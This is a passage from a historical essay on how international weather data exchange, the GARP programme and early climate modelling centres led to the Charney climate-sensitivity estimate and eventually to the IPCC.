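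There is good evidence that states valued the exchange. Cuba and the United States, for example, kept trading weather reports during the missile crisis of 1962. Commerce was a greater threat. In the 1980s and early 1990s several governments pressed their weather services to earn money, and France objected that American companies were using French observations to sell forecasts back to France. The WMO's 1995 congress nearly broke down before it agreed unanimously, in Resolution 40, that members would share "essential" data freely. According to Eos, Russia stopped sending its weather radar data two weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some European agencies held back data in return, but both sides still exchanged the essential data required under Resolution 40.

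But countries stay in the exchange out of self-interest, because they need their neighbours' balloon readings to forecast tomorrow's weather. Edwards told Eos that the WMO "can urge and cajole" but cannot make any country do anything. Taking part in the exchange does not mean a government has agreed to anything about the climate in 2100.

Edwards's main example is the administration of George W. Bush. In 2002 it acknowledged in an official report that the world was warming and that human activity was a significant cause, while still refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on emissions. This supports the claim that the finding had become hard to deny, since the administration had strong political reasons to deny it. Edwards also makes the stronger claim that the global infrastructure helped to transfer power from states to scientific organisations. The example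 counts against this claim, because the United States kept full control of its energy policy, the power that mattered, even though it accepted the measurements.

The dates are also a problem for him. By his own account, political leaders in many countries resisted the predictions of warming for three decades, objecting that they came from theory and computers. For much of that time, their weather services were exchanging data every day through the World Weather Watch. The objection finally weakened when the warming grew large enough to stand out from natural variation. The network was needed to detect that warming, but no network could have shown it convincingly in 1970.

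Acceptance of climate science has also not proved permanent, and a state can evidently reject what scientists learn from the observation network while still relying on it. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a con job, while the American weather service continued to exchange its observations with the rest of the world.

The argument still holds in a weaker form, because a minister who doubted a report of warming could ask the national weather service, which had supplied some of the readings and employed people who could check the rest. That made the measurements harder to dismiss as foreign or invented, although checking them could not establish how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

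## How modelling centres turned weather research into climate estimates

Scientists had to calculate the effect of doubled carbon dioxide on temperature. Thermometer records could not show it, however well corrected, because carbon dioxide had not doubled while anyone was measuring. For the calculation, scientists used computer programs that meteorologists had written to study the winds and improve weather forecasts.

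### Grids and time steps

In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a way of forecasting the weather by arithmetic. He divided the map into cells, gave each one its measured pressure, temperature and wind, and used the laws of physics to calculate how neighbouring cells would change one another. His trial forecast covered eight hours over western Europe. According to the American Institute of Physics, it took him six weeks of pencil work and produced a pressure far above anything ever observed.

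Electronic computers made the method practical. In 1950 Jule Charney's group at Princeton calculated a forecast for North America from 270 points about 700 km apart, in steps of three hours. The 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce, including the time spent printing and sorting punched cards.

A general circulation model extends the grid over a hemisphere or the whole globe and stacks it in layers. At each point the program stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity. Some of its equations describe how differences in pressure push the air and how the Earth's rotation turns it. Others track mass, heat and water. The program uses all of them to calculate the state of the air a few minutes later, then starts again from the result.

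Suppose a cell is 500 km wide, the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second, and the cell to the west is 2°C cooler. In a 20-minute step, the wind carries in 12 km of the cooler air, 2.4 per cent of the cell's width, so the cell cools by about 0.05°C. The program then adds the heat gained from sunlight and condensing vapour, subtracts the heat lost as infrared radiation, and repeats the calculation for every other cell in every layer. A simulated year takes 26,280 steps.

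The steps have to be short because the calculation breaks down if a disturbance can cross more than about one cell in one step, and some waves in the air cross 500 km in under half an hour. Halving the grid spacing therefore takes eight times the work, because there are four times as many cells and twice as many steps. Edwards (2000), in *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling*, reproduces one laboratory's figures for its own computers, which became 3,000 times more powerful between 1956 and 1974. That is enough to halve the spacing three times, but not four.

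Clouds are far smaller than the grid cells, so modellers have to represent them with simplified rules called parameterisations, which the planners of GATE hoped to improve. One early rule mixed heat and moisture upwards whenever a layer of air became both saturated and unstable. Modellers can adjust such a rule until the model's present climate looks right, but the rule may still be wrong for a warmer climate.

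### A weekend at the UCLA Medical School

In the mid-1960s Warren Washington, a young scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, went to Los Angeles to help test how far ahead the weather could be predicted. Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built a two-layer global model of the atmosphere at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Mintz had permission to use the medical school's computer at weekends. In his memoir, excerpted in UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, Washington recalls staying up all Saturday night with the programmer. They took an existing long run, changed the temperatures slightly at one moment, and ran the model again from there.

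The difference between the two runs grew for about four weeks and then levelled off. By then the runs had entirely different storms but the same averages. A climate run, unlike a forecast, can therefore start from almost any plausible state. Norman Phillips, who built the first working circulation model at Princeton in 1955, began with still air and obtained a realistic jet stream.

Washington showed his graph to Charney, who was leading the American panel that prepared the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966). The panel tried several models, and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2024) quotes the results. In a model from the US Weather Bureau, small errors grew slowly for 30 days and then doubled every six or seven days. The panel distrusted the slow start because the model's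 winds had been repeating themselves in a way that real winds do not. It preferred the UCLA model, in which all predictability in the northern hemisphere disappeared after 19 to 29 days, depending on the form of the original error. Using a doubling time of five days, the panel put the limit of predictability at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

If errors double every five days, a starting error E grows to E × 2^(t/5) after t days. Over two weeks that is a factor of 2^2.8, or about 7. Suppose that two winter days picked at random differ by 7°C, so that a forecast with an error that large is no better than a guess. (The figure is invented, and in practice the growth slows as the error approaches its ceiling.)

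| Error at the start | Forecast becomes worthless after |
|---|---|
| 4°C | 4 days |
| 2°C | 9 days |
| 1°C | 14 days |
| 0.5°C | 19 days |

Each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by the same five days, whether it comes from putting the first instruments in an empty ocean or from doubling an already dense network. In the 1950s the best computer forecasts were fairly good for up to three days, far short of the possible two weeks. Observing the empty oceans was the obvious way to gain some of the remaining days. No country could reach the limit by improving only its own stations. If errors had doubled every day, each halving would have gained only one day, and Charney would have had a much weaker case for asking governments to observe the whole planet.

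The estimate rested on an optimistic assumption, because the panel compared a model only with itself. A forecaster's model also differs from the real atmosphere, and better observations alone cannot remove that error. Shen and colleagues regard the two-week limit as a reasonable extrapolation rather than fundamental physics, and compare it to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the growth of computing power. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz cautiously suggested a limit of three weeks.

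Lorenz argued in 1963 that a tiny error eventually spoils any detailed forecast, however good the model. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), the usual limit for forecasting the large-scale pattern of pressure is still two weeks, while for rainfall from individual storm systems it is only a day or two.

### Who built the centres

Four centres did much of the modelling that mattered for GARP and for later climate research, and GARP founded none of them.

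| Centre | Who paid | When it began | What GARP did for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), Princeton | US Weather Bureau, later NOAA | 1955 | Connected it with other groups |
| National Center for Atmospheric Research, Colorado | National Science Foundation | 1960, with its own model from 1964 | Connected it with other groups |
| Meteorological Office, Britain | British government | Weather service since 1854, circulation model from the 1960s | Connected it with other groups |
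| European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Reading | European governments | Convention signed 1973, in force 1975 | Fed it with data |

GFDL began as a small section of the Weather Bureau. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had started the Princeton forecasting project, pressed for its creation after Phillips's success, and Joseph Smagorinsky ran it. Smagorinsky recruited Syukuro Manabe from Tokyo and gave him a large staff of programmers. By the mid-1960s they had a nine-layer model, though it covered only one hemisphere and had a uniform damp surface instead of land and sea. Smagorinsky then became busy with planning GARP, and Edwards reports that Manabe in effect took over the modelling. This handover may have been GARP's most direct contribution to climate research at GFDL.

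At NCAR, Washington and Akira Kasahara began their own model in 1964, three years before GARP. In the late 1970s their successors gradually abandoned it for a Community Climate Model that university scientists could also use. They took the first version from an Australian forecasting group and much of the second, in 1981, from ECMWF. NCAR decided to use one program for both forecasts and climate, partly to save money. Its modellers had also noticed that forecasts one or two weeks ahead went wrong largely because the model drifted from the real climate towards its own. Correcting the model's climate would therefore improve its forecasts, which supports Verner Suomi's argument that forecasting and climate modelling were closely related.

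The British Meteorological Office, a national weather service, took up circulation modelling as research. Its head, John Mason, had attacked the GARP plan at Lucerne. Heymann, Achermann and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Science*, place Mason and Manabe among the scientists who used climate models mainly to understand the atmosphere, and James Hansen and Bert Bolin among those who used them to predict. The distinction is useful because governments later wanted predictions from models whose builders had often had other aims.

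ECMWF has the strongest connection with GARP. European governments planned the centre separately, in talks on scientific cooperation that began in 1967, but gave it nearly the same task as GARP. *Weather and climate forecasting*, which dates the centre to 1976, describes its goal as forecasting four to ten days ahead, at a time when skilful ten-day forecasts were little more than a hope. The centre issued its first regular forecasts in August 1979, during the Global Weather Experiment, and later produced one of the main sets of global analyses from the experiment's observations. Without GARP, European governments would probably still have created the centre, but it would have had much worse data over the oceans.

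GARP also had a programme on numerical experimentation, through which modellers compared methods. One of these was the spectral method, which represents winds and temperatures as sums of waves around the globe instead of separate values at grid points. Two Australians, William Bourke and Barrie Hunt, developed techniques for it while visiting GFDL in the early 1970s. GFDL then imported Bourke's computer program from Australia, and a member of his team took a version to NCAR. GARP's programme held a symposium on spectral methods in 1974, but the method, like many others, spread mostly through visits.

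The UCLA model spread in the same way. Edwards thinks UCLA had more influence on other groups than any other laboratory, because its graduates took the model with them and the laboratory welcomed visitors. In 1972 the Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS), a NASA laboratory in New York, adopted a later version. So when Hansen began to study carbon dioxide at GISS, he had access to the same line of models that Charney had used to reach his two-week limit in 1966.

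### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

GFDL's first influential result on carbon dioxide came from a calculation for a single column of air, not a circulation model. Manabe and Richard Wetherald published it in 1967. The column represented the average of the whole planet and had no winds or geography. Sunlight entered at the top, each layer absorbed and emitted infrared radiation, and the program ran until the column lost as much energy as it gained. Radiation alone would have made the air near the ground far too hot relative to the air above, so whenever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, the program mixed heat upwards, as rising air does.

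Manabe and Wetherald then doubled the carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 ppm. When they held the amount of water vapour constant, the surface warmed by about 1.3°C. But warmer air can hold more vapour, which is a powerful greenhouse gas. When they instead held the relative humidity constant, so that the vapour increased with the temperature, the surface warmed by about 2.4°C.

The column model was simple enough for other scientists to check more or less by hand, but it could not show whether relative humidity would really stay constant, how snow and ice would respond, or where the warming would be greatest. Manabe and Wetherald took up these questions in 1975 with a circulation model, the first in which anyone had doubled carbon dioxide. The model covered a slice of one hemisphere with an idealised continent and ocean, no seasons and fixed clouds. The surface warmed by about 3°C on average, and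 by much more near the pole, where melting snow and ice exposed darker ground.

### Charney's five days at Woods Hole

In July 1979 the National Academy of Sciences assembled nine scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to review such calculations for the White House. Charney chaired the group, which included Arakawa and Bolin. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), left aside how much fuel people would burn and addressed only how much the surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, a quantity called the climate sensitivity.

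They first estimated it without a circulation model. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space by about 4 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it again loses as much heat as it gains. If each degree of warming increases the loss by λ watts per square metre, the total warming is:

ΔT = 4 ÷ λ

If only the planet's temperature changed, λ would be about 4 and the warming 1°C. Extra water vapour traps heat and cuts λ to about 2, which raises the warming to 2°C. Shrinking snow and ice reduce λ further, to about 1.7, for a warming of 2.4°C. The panel thought λ could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction, which gives a range of 1.6°C to about 4.5°C. The range extends further above 2.4°C than below it because the same error in λ changes the warming more when λ is small.

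The panel used five runs for its main estimate, three by Manabe's group at GFDL and two by Hansen's at GISS. Only one had been published. Another was in a manuscript and a third in a research proposal, and the panel learned of the other two privately.

| Run | Geography | Seasons | Could clouds change? | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL 1 | Idealised slice of a hemisphere | No | No | 3°C |
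| GFDL 2 | Idealised slice of a hemisphere | No | Yes | 3°C |
| GFDL 3 | Realistic globe | Yes | No | 2°C |
| GISS 1 | Realistic globe | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C |
| GISS 2 | Realistic globe | No | Yes | 3.9°C |

GFDL 3 had used four times the normal carbon dioxide, and the panel halved its warming because that rule had worked for GFDL 2. The panel could not use the British Meteorological Office's results because the Office's modellers had fixed the sea temperature and the extent of sea ice in advance, which largely prevented the surface from warming.

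Arakawa examined why the two groups disagreed. The GFDL rule for storms moved moisture upwards only when a layer of air was saturated and unstable, which probably left the upper air too dry. In the GISS model, rising clouds did not mix with the drier air around them, so they climbed too high and probably left the upper air too moist. When Hansen's group put the GFDL rule into a version of its own model, much less vapour and cloud reached those heights. The snow line was also too close to the pole in the first two GFDL runs and too close to the equator in the first GISS run, which gave the GISS model too much snow to lose.

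The panel therefore treated GFDL's lowest figure, 2°C, as a lower bound and the 3.5°C from the first GISS run, the more realistic of the two, as an upper bound. It then widened the range to allow for errors the models might share. It subtracted only 0.5°C at the bottom because it had found no strong process that would reduce the warming, and added 1°C at the top because high clouds were so uncertain. This gave 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value. The panel admitted that its bounds were "at best informed guesses".

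The famous range had a small basis, two groups of models and some rounding, but the column calculations and the arithmetic with λ pointed to similar values, and none of the models gave a negligible warming. A critic who distrusted the clouds in Manabe's models could compare the results from Hansen's. Still, the range was less certain than many readers supposed. Hansen (2024), in *Charney's Puzzle*, reports that Charney later explained it as meaning at least a 50 per cent chance that the true value lay inside.

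The panel's members also knew the models. Charney and colleagues correctly described the two models as independently constructed, but Arakawa, a panel member, had co-written the UCLA model from which the GISS model descended. Few people other than modellers could have done his job on the panel. The modellers' ties owed something to GARP, but its great observing experiment cannot have contributed much to the range, because aircraft and ships were still collecting the data when the panel met. The panel complained that nobody had observations of clouds detailed enough to test the models.

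The Charney report also warned that the oceans might absorb heat for decades and delay the warming, so that by the time people noticed it, much more would be unavoidable. Hansen argues that the delay depends on climate sensitivity and lasts for centuries, longer than the panel estimated. He thinks Charney was wise or lucky to ask about the eventual warming, because an estimate for the coming decades would soon have proved wrong.

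### The range since 1979

Hansen's group took three years to work out why its model was so sensitive. By his account, doubled carbon dioxide alone would have warmed it by 1.2°C, feedbacks from water vapour, snow and ice raised the warming to 2.4°C, and a slight decrease in cloud brought it to about 4°C. Manabe's global model, with the same feedbacks except for clouds, warmed by 2°C. Most of the disagreement in 1979 therefore came from clouds, which the panel itself judged to be among the weakest parts of the models.

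The range hardly moved for four decades. The IPCC was still giving 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. By "likely" it means a chance of at least two in three, so the newer range is narrower than Charney's and stated with more confidence. The improvement came from combining knowledge of clouds and other feedbacks with the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from past climates, including the last ice age, and not simply from faster computers. Hansen, who also relies on past climates, has argued since 2023 for a sensitivity above 4°C.

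## How the programme's scientists brought climate to governments, 1968–1988

Charney's panel was responding to one government. Many governments had already considered climate at a United Nations conference in 1972, but GARP's leaders had done little to bring that about. In the late 1960s they were busy with forecasting. A scientist quoted by AIP remembered climate as "a very subordinate field", and some people doubted that the WMO should continue working in climatology.

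The growing environmental movement made that position hard to keep. In 1969 the WMO called for worldwide monitoring of the climate and of pollutants, including carbon dioxide. That year ICSU founded the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), which promoted the first extensive studies of how carbon moves through the air, water and living things. SCOPE was separate from GARP, and in the 1980s it produced the most important report.

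### Stockholm, 1971 and 1972

In 1970 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a month-long study of environmental problems, but all except one of the participants lived in the United States. MIT therefore sponsored a more international meeting the next year, the Study of Man's Impact on Climate (SMIC), hosted by two Swedish academies. Thirty atmospheric scientists from 14 countries wrote the resulting report, *Inadvertent climate modification*. They met in Stockholm for three weeks from 28 June 1971, according to *SMIC会議の概要*, Yano's (1972) summary for Japanese meteorologists. Japan sent the director of its Meteorological Research Institute, and Syukuro Manabe came from Princeton.

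The participants disagreed about whether the Earth was more likely to warm because of greenhouse gases or cool because of particles of pollution in the air. But they agreed that the risk was serious, partly because melting polar ice would add to any warming. They thought human activity could cause a dangerous change within a hundred years, and asked for a large international monitoring programme and more work with computer models.

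The organisers had planned the study as preparation for the UN Conference on the Human Environment, which met in Stockholm in June 1972. AIP reports that conference delegates had to read the study. The conference led to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and recommended that the WMO and ICSU continue GARP, partly to find out what causes the climate to change and whether people are responsible. Bert Bolin quoted this recommendation in a foreword that the history blog All Our Yesterdays reproduces.

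So governments asked GARP to investigate human influence on the climate after their delegates had read a study that GARP had not organised. A university and two academies had brought the concern to them, using private and public money. This counts against the view that GARP's own network did so. GARP was important at the next step, because the delegates could assign the question to an existing programme.

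### The 1974 conference

The Joint Organizing Committee took up the question in London in March 1973 and proposed a conference on the physical basis of climate. GARP's *Report of the Ninth Session of the Joint Organizing Committee* (1974), from a meeting in Canberra that January, contains the plan. UNEP would pay $70,000, nearly half of what the WMO and ICSU together were putting into GARP's central fund that year. The United States lent John Kutzbach of the University of Wisconsin to GARP's staff for six months to make the arrangements. About 70 scientists met outside Stockholm from 29 July to 10 August, with Bolin as chair.

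The committee asked them to outline a workable approach to modelling the climate, propose studies of how sensitive it is to natural and man-made influences, work out what observations the models needed, and draw up a plan for GARP's second objective. The ten topics included clouds, sea ice, soil moisture, the ozone layer and carbon dioxide, and covered periods from one year to about 100,000 years. Bolin reviewed carbon dioxide himself.

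The planners thought choosing a model was the hardest problem, and they doubted that general circulation models were the right choice. Modellers had built these to simulate the atmosphere in detail and had treated the sea and land crudely. The models were also too slow. Even a next-generation computer would need about a year to simulate a century of climate, and researchers would want many such runs. The planners therefore favoured simpler models that calculated averages directly, with equations for quantities such as the mean wind and the heat that storms carry towards the poles. They would use the detailed models to test and adjust the simpler ones.

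This was a reasonable judgement in 1974, but five years later Charney's panel took its main estimate from circulation models, and computers improved enough for such models to dominate the subject.

The results appeared in April 1975 as GARP's *The physical basis of climate and climate modelling*, a 265-page volume with the position papers as appendices. One of these papers, *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975), examined whether climate could be predicted despite the two-week limit on weather forecasts. Bolin wrote in the foreword that climatic variability and possible change were "still essentially unpredictable", which was a reason to do research but gave ministers nothing to act on.

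### "Understanding Climatic Change", 1975

The American GARP committee published its own plan in the same year. Lawrence Gates of the Rand Corporation and Yale Mintz of UCLA chaired its panel on climatic variation, whose members included Charney, Lorenz, Manabe and Warren Washington. The panel wanted a national research programme with one part to collect and analyse climate data, one to improve the models, and one to monitor conditions such as ice cover and sea temperature. The monitoring could serve as "a national watchdog for climatic change". The panel also proposed an international programme as the "logical successor" to GARP in matters of climate, and two "International Climatic Decades" of shared observation from 1980 to 2000.

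The argument for all this was mostly about food. World grain reserves were only a few per cent of a year's consumption, the Ukrainian harvest had been poor in 1972, and drought had driven millions of people from their homes in Asia and central Africa. The panel warned the country against being unprepared for a climatic catastrophe, natural or man-made, but did not predict one. It listed sunlight, the land surface, cloud, pollution and ice as influences that modellers should test, and did not mention carbon dioxide separately. Gates and Mintz were frank about how little anyone knew. They described the difficulty as "don't know" squared, because the officials who would have to pay might not know that the scientists did not know. They hoped the report would at least make those officials aware of how little the scientists knew.

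Such a plan could get the government's attention because federal agencies were involved in preparing it, as the list of people at the front of the National Academy of Sciences report shows. Robert White, then head of NOAA, took part in the parent committee by invitation. The State Department, the Department of Defense, NASA and four other agencies sent liaison representatives. NOAA and the National Science Foundation paid for the committee's work. An official who received the report could therefore ask a colleague who had followed its preparation. NOAA would presumably have run much of the proposed programme, so White had an institutional as well as a scientific interest in it.

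Congress created a national climate programme in 1978, and the international successor to GARP followed two years later. The panel does not deserve all the credit because, as it acknowledged, SMIC had already made some of the same recommendations.

### From the WMO's panel to a climate programme

When the General Assembly asked for a study of climate change in 1974, the WMO's Executive Committee appointed a panel of experts. William Gibbs, the head of Australia's weather service, was first author on its final report in 1977. He had attended the GARP committee's January 1974 meeting as an invited expert, although he may have been invited out of courtesy because the meeting was in Canberra. The panel largely dismissed talk of an approaching ice age. According to Zillman, it also stressed that countries should make better use of what they already knew about the climate to live with its natural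 swings. This advice was useful and suited the weather services, which held most of that knowledge.

Scientists who wanted more than this had trouble reaching senior politicians at home, and the officials they knew had little influence. AIP quotes a scholar's view that in many countries research was more likely to affect international policy than domestic policy. White could work at both levels because he ran an American agency and represented the United States at the WMO. He could use American commitments to persuade the WMO to do more, then use the WMO's plans to persuade the American government.

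In 1978 the WMO, ICSU and UNEP held a workshop near Vienna to plan a world conference on climate. White chaired the committee that organised the conference, which the WMO convened in Geneva in February 1979 with ICSU and the UN agencies for food, health, education and the environment. About 100 invited experts stayed for a second week, and at the end of it the organisers issued an appeal to nations. They could agree only on "serious concern" that human activity might change the climate, but added that governments should prepare "to redirect, if necessary, the operations of many aspects of the world economy".

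Few politicians noticed, but the weather services did, and at the WMO's congress in Geneva in April and May their representatives set up a World Climate Programme, with parts for data, practical applications, research and the effects of climate on society. They also considered calling a conference of ministers but decided it was too early. So far, governments had accepted only a research programme, which their weather directors had approved on their behalf.

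The research part became the WCRP. The WMO and ICSU sponsored it jointly, as they had GARP, and it took over GARP's organisation and its support from the WMO. A committee of scientists again set the priorities, with twelve members at first, the same number as GARP's committee had in 1974. The International Science Council gives the WCRP's aims as finding out how far climate can be predicted and how much people influence it, so GARP's second objective had become the whole purpose of its successor.

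Like GARP, the WCRP had hardly any research money of its own. Its scientists agreed which questions mattered most over the next five or ten years and who should work on each. They then asked their own governments to pay, with an international plan as support. One early project combined several countries' satellite data on clouds, which Charney's panel had badly needed in 1979.

### From Villach to the IPCC

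UNEP's director, the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba, did much to bring about the next step. From 1980 UNEP, the WMO and ICSU invited scientists to a series of meetings at Villach. At the October 1985 meeting, scientists were surprised by new calculations showing that methane and other gases from farms and factories were adding about as much warming as carbon dioxide. The change they had expected in about a century, when carbon dioxide doubled, would therefore come in about half that time. Bolin recalled that the issue "suddenly" became much more urgent.

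Until then, scientific bodies had avoided telling governments what to do. When journalists asked a SCOPE leader what governments should do about one of its reports, he said they should read it. When they asked what should come next, he said they should read it again. The scientists at Villach were free to go further because they spoke as individuals. They said governments should take their conclusions into account in policies on development and greenhouse gas emissions.

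Much of the evidence came from a SCOPE assessment that Bolin was working on, not from a GARP or WCRP report. The two programmes had contributed to the models and weather records behind the assessment, but the group that compiled the findings belonged to ICSU's environmental side. The political push for the meetings came from UNEP, which had not existed when GARP began.

In 1986 the three sponsors set up a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with Bolin as a member. It had little money, relied on a few private foundations, and had links with outspoken environmentalists. A workshop at Bellagio in 1987 proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Some of those present then helped to plan a conference that the Canadian government held in Toronto in June 1988 with UNEP and the WMO. The participants there, mostly scientists, called on the world to cut its emissions to 20 per cent below the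 1988 level by 2005. (Emissions had instead risen by more than a third by then.)

Accounts differ on who did most to create the IPCC. Zillman, who directed Australia's weather service for many years, emphasises the WMO's 1987 congress, where many delegations asked for authoritative information. AIP gives the main role to the United States. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a treaty, while conservatives in the Reagan administration feared what the independent advisers might say next and preferred a panel that governments controlled. Both accounts could be true, since the American delegation could press its view through the congress. If AIP is right, some officials supported the IPCC because they wanted to restrain the scientists who had warned them.

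The WMO and UNEP founded the panel in 1988 without ICSU, which had been an equal partner in GARP. Every participating government had to agree to a report. AIP argues that some supporters of this rule hoped it would paralyse the panel, but that the panel could still work because nearly all the delegates were scientists, who were used to giving reasons for their objections. A small country without a climate scientist could send someone from its weather service. If AIP is right, the weather services had, without anyone planning it, given almost every country officials who could follow the argument.

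### Five careers

*The First 2 Decades of WCRP and its Accomplishments*, by Gordon McBean, lists the early chairmen of the WCRP's scientific committee. McBean joined the committee in 1984 and later chaired it, so he knew some of them as colleagues. For GARP, the committee's attendance list from January 1974 is better evidence than later recollections. The least certain entry below, that Joseph Smagorinsky led the academy's second panel on carbon dioxide, comes from LittleSis, an online database of connections between influential people.

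| Scientist | Part in GARP | Part in the WCRP | Other climate role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert Bolin | Chaired the Joint Organizing Committee, 1968–71; still a member in 1974 | Helped to plan its forerunner's work on climate | Chaired the 1974 conference; first chairman of the IPCC, 1988 | AIP; GARP; International Science Council |
| Robert White | Invited participant in the American GARP committee | Chaired the conference that called for a climate programme | Represented the United States at the WMO | National Academy of Sciences; Zillman |
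| Joseph Smagorinsky | Officer of the Joint Organizing Committee in 1974 | Chaired the scientific committee, 1980–81 | Headed the academy's second carbon dioxide panel, 1982 | GARP; McBean; LittleSis |
| John Houghton | Not on the committee in 1974 | Chaired the scientific committee, 1982–84 | Chaired the IPCC's working group on science from 1988 | GARP; McBean |
| John Mason | Not on the committee in 1974; had opposed the plan in 1967 | Chaired the scientific committee, 1985–88 | Headed the British Meteorological Office until 1983 | GARP; McBean |

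Only Bolin and Smagorinsky appear in the 1974 list as members of GARP's central committee. White became involved as a government official. Houghton and Mason better illustrate the tie between the WCRP and a national weather service. Houghton succeeded Mason as head of the Meteorological Office in 1983, and Mason succeeded Houghton as chairman of the WCRP's committee soon afterwards.

Bolin's career fits the claim best, but GARP was only part of even his qualification for the IPCC. By 1988 he had also advised on greenhouse gases and helped to write the SCOPE report, and either would have made him an obvious candidate. GARP had given him twenty years' practice in getting Soviet and American scientists, weather directors and academics to accept the same document.

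### What the scientists passed on

Invitations are the easiest tie to trace. The plan for the 1974 conference named 15 speakers, five of them from the United States. Four of those five, Lorenz, Manabe, Cecil Leith and Abraham Oort, were members of the American panel or consultants to it, as was Kutzbach, the conference's secretary. Three of the 15 speakers, Bolin, Akio Arakawa and Leith, joined Charney's nine-member panel in 1979. LittleSis' *Cecil E Leith* lists Leith's membership. Organisers in the 1970s had few experts on climate models to choose from. AIP estimates that scientists published only about 75 papers on climate change in 1975. Some of these experts would have met without GARP, but GARP paid for a full-time staff that kept their names and addresses.

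The scientists also learned how to review a subject. AIP and the International Science Council both regard the method of the 1979 conference as a model for later ones. The organisers chose the participants and commissioned review papers, which were circulated, discussed and revised before the experts met to draw conclusions. The 1974 conference had already used much of this method. Its planners invited specialists, promised to distribute the opening papers beforehand, asked for a critical review of each topic, and divided the participants into groups that had to draft a report by the second week. The 1979 organisers improved on this by having the reviews revised before the meeting, and the IPCC later added review by governments.

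The scientists' access to weather directors often depended on one person holding two posts. Warren Godson, who spoke for ICSU at the Canberra meeting, was also president of the WMO's Commission for Atmospheric Sciences. The committee wanted the commission's president among the organisers of its climate conference, so it got a man whom both parent bodies trusted. Victor Bugaev, who had planned the World Weather Watch with Harry Wexler, was an officer of the same committee. A proposal that these men backed had support in the WMO before it came to a vote.

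Agreed comparisons of models took longer to develop. In these, each group runs its model under the same conditions, so any difference in the results must come from the models. In 1973, GARP's working group on numerical experimentation suggested that modellers test their mathematical techniques in a standard series of experiments. The Joint Organizing Committee liked the aim but was not sure that a "competition" was the best way to achieve it, and modellers may well have been reluctant to enter a contest they could lose. The committee asked for "suitable intercomparisons" instead.

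Gates's appointment is the clearest case of a GARP appointment that led to a later report. In January 1974 the committee approved him as the leader of its group on climate modelling. In April 1978 it held a conference in Washington on how well climate models performed, how they compared and how sensitive they were. Gates edited the proceedings, *Report of the JOC Study Conference on Climate Models* (Gates, 1979). In February 1979 he presented an overview paper to the World Climate Conference. The *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* give its title as "The Physical Basis of Climate", the subject GARP had chosen for its Stockholm meeting five years before. Bolin contributed another of the overview papers.

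Nobody recorded why the organisers chose Gates, and he had other qualifications, including his work on the American report of 1975. But the first step is certain, because the committee that appointed him also held the 1978 conference. The WCRP later made such comparisons routine through its Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which began in the 1990s. Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments for the project, and the IPCC uses the results in its reports to governments.

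## How much of the credit belongs to the networks

Scientists do not gain influence over governments just by knowing how to reach one another. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) tried to explain where such influence comes from. He begins with officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem, do not know what their own country's interests are, and ask experts to explain the problem. If experts in several countries agree, and some of them gain positions in ministries and international offices, governments may come to want similar policies without a powerful state forcing them to.

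Haas calls such a group an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a field and share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. GARP could help with some of this. By 1985 its veterans largely agreed that greenhouse gases warm the planet, and they trusted the same kinds of models and measurements. Fewer agreed on a policy. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (Hughes, 2024) cites research on the Villach conference which found that many scientists avoided proposing policies because they feared losing their authority as scientists. The officials and campaigners who joined the workshops later in the 1980s were more willing to propose them.

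Even so, the theory fits the events of the 1980s well. The experts at Villach agreed on the danger, Mostafa Tolba and Bert Bolin took their conclusions to the international organisations, and Bolin became the IPCC's first chairman. Matthew Paterson, whom Hughes quotes in another chapter, wrote in 1996 that the IPCC showed the epistemic community "at its most organised". GARP had brought several of these people together, so on this reading it deserves a good part of the credit.

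The theory is hard to test, however. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most of the research consists of single case studies of groups of scientists. A single case in which experts gave a warning and governments responded cannot show whether the governments would have responded anyway. The contributors to Haas's special issue tried to address this by comparing countries or by following officials' beliefs over time. The evidence is strongest that the networks made the discovery possible, weaker that they made it credible in other countries, and weakest that they made governments act.

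### Making the discovery possible

In February 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, a British steam engineer, read a paper to the Royal Meteorological Society. He calculated from the records of 200 weather stations that the world had warmed by about 0.005°C a year over the previous half-century, or a quarter of a degree. He estimated that carbon dioxide from burning fuel accounted for 0.003°C of the yearly rise. Weather services had been publishing and exchanging such records for decades. The meteorologists at the meeting were sceptical, and no government took notice.

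Callendar's case shows that a network of weather data was not enough. It is a less useful test of whether governments would have ignored a warning, because he gave none. He thought the extra warmth would help farmers in the north and put off the next ice age. He also had no reliable measurements of carbon dioxide and no computer to work out how the rest of the atmosphere would respond. As Hughes explains, it took better computer models, a measured rise in carbon dioxide and more support for international cooperation before scientists took a sustained interest.

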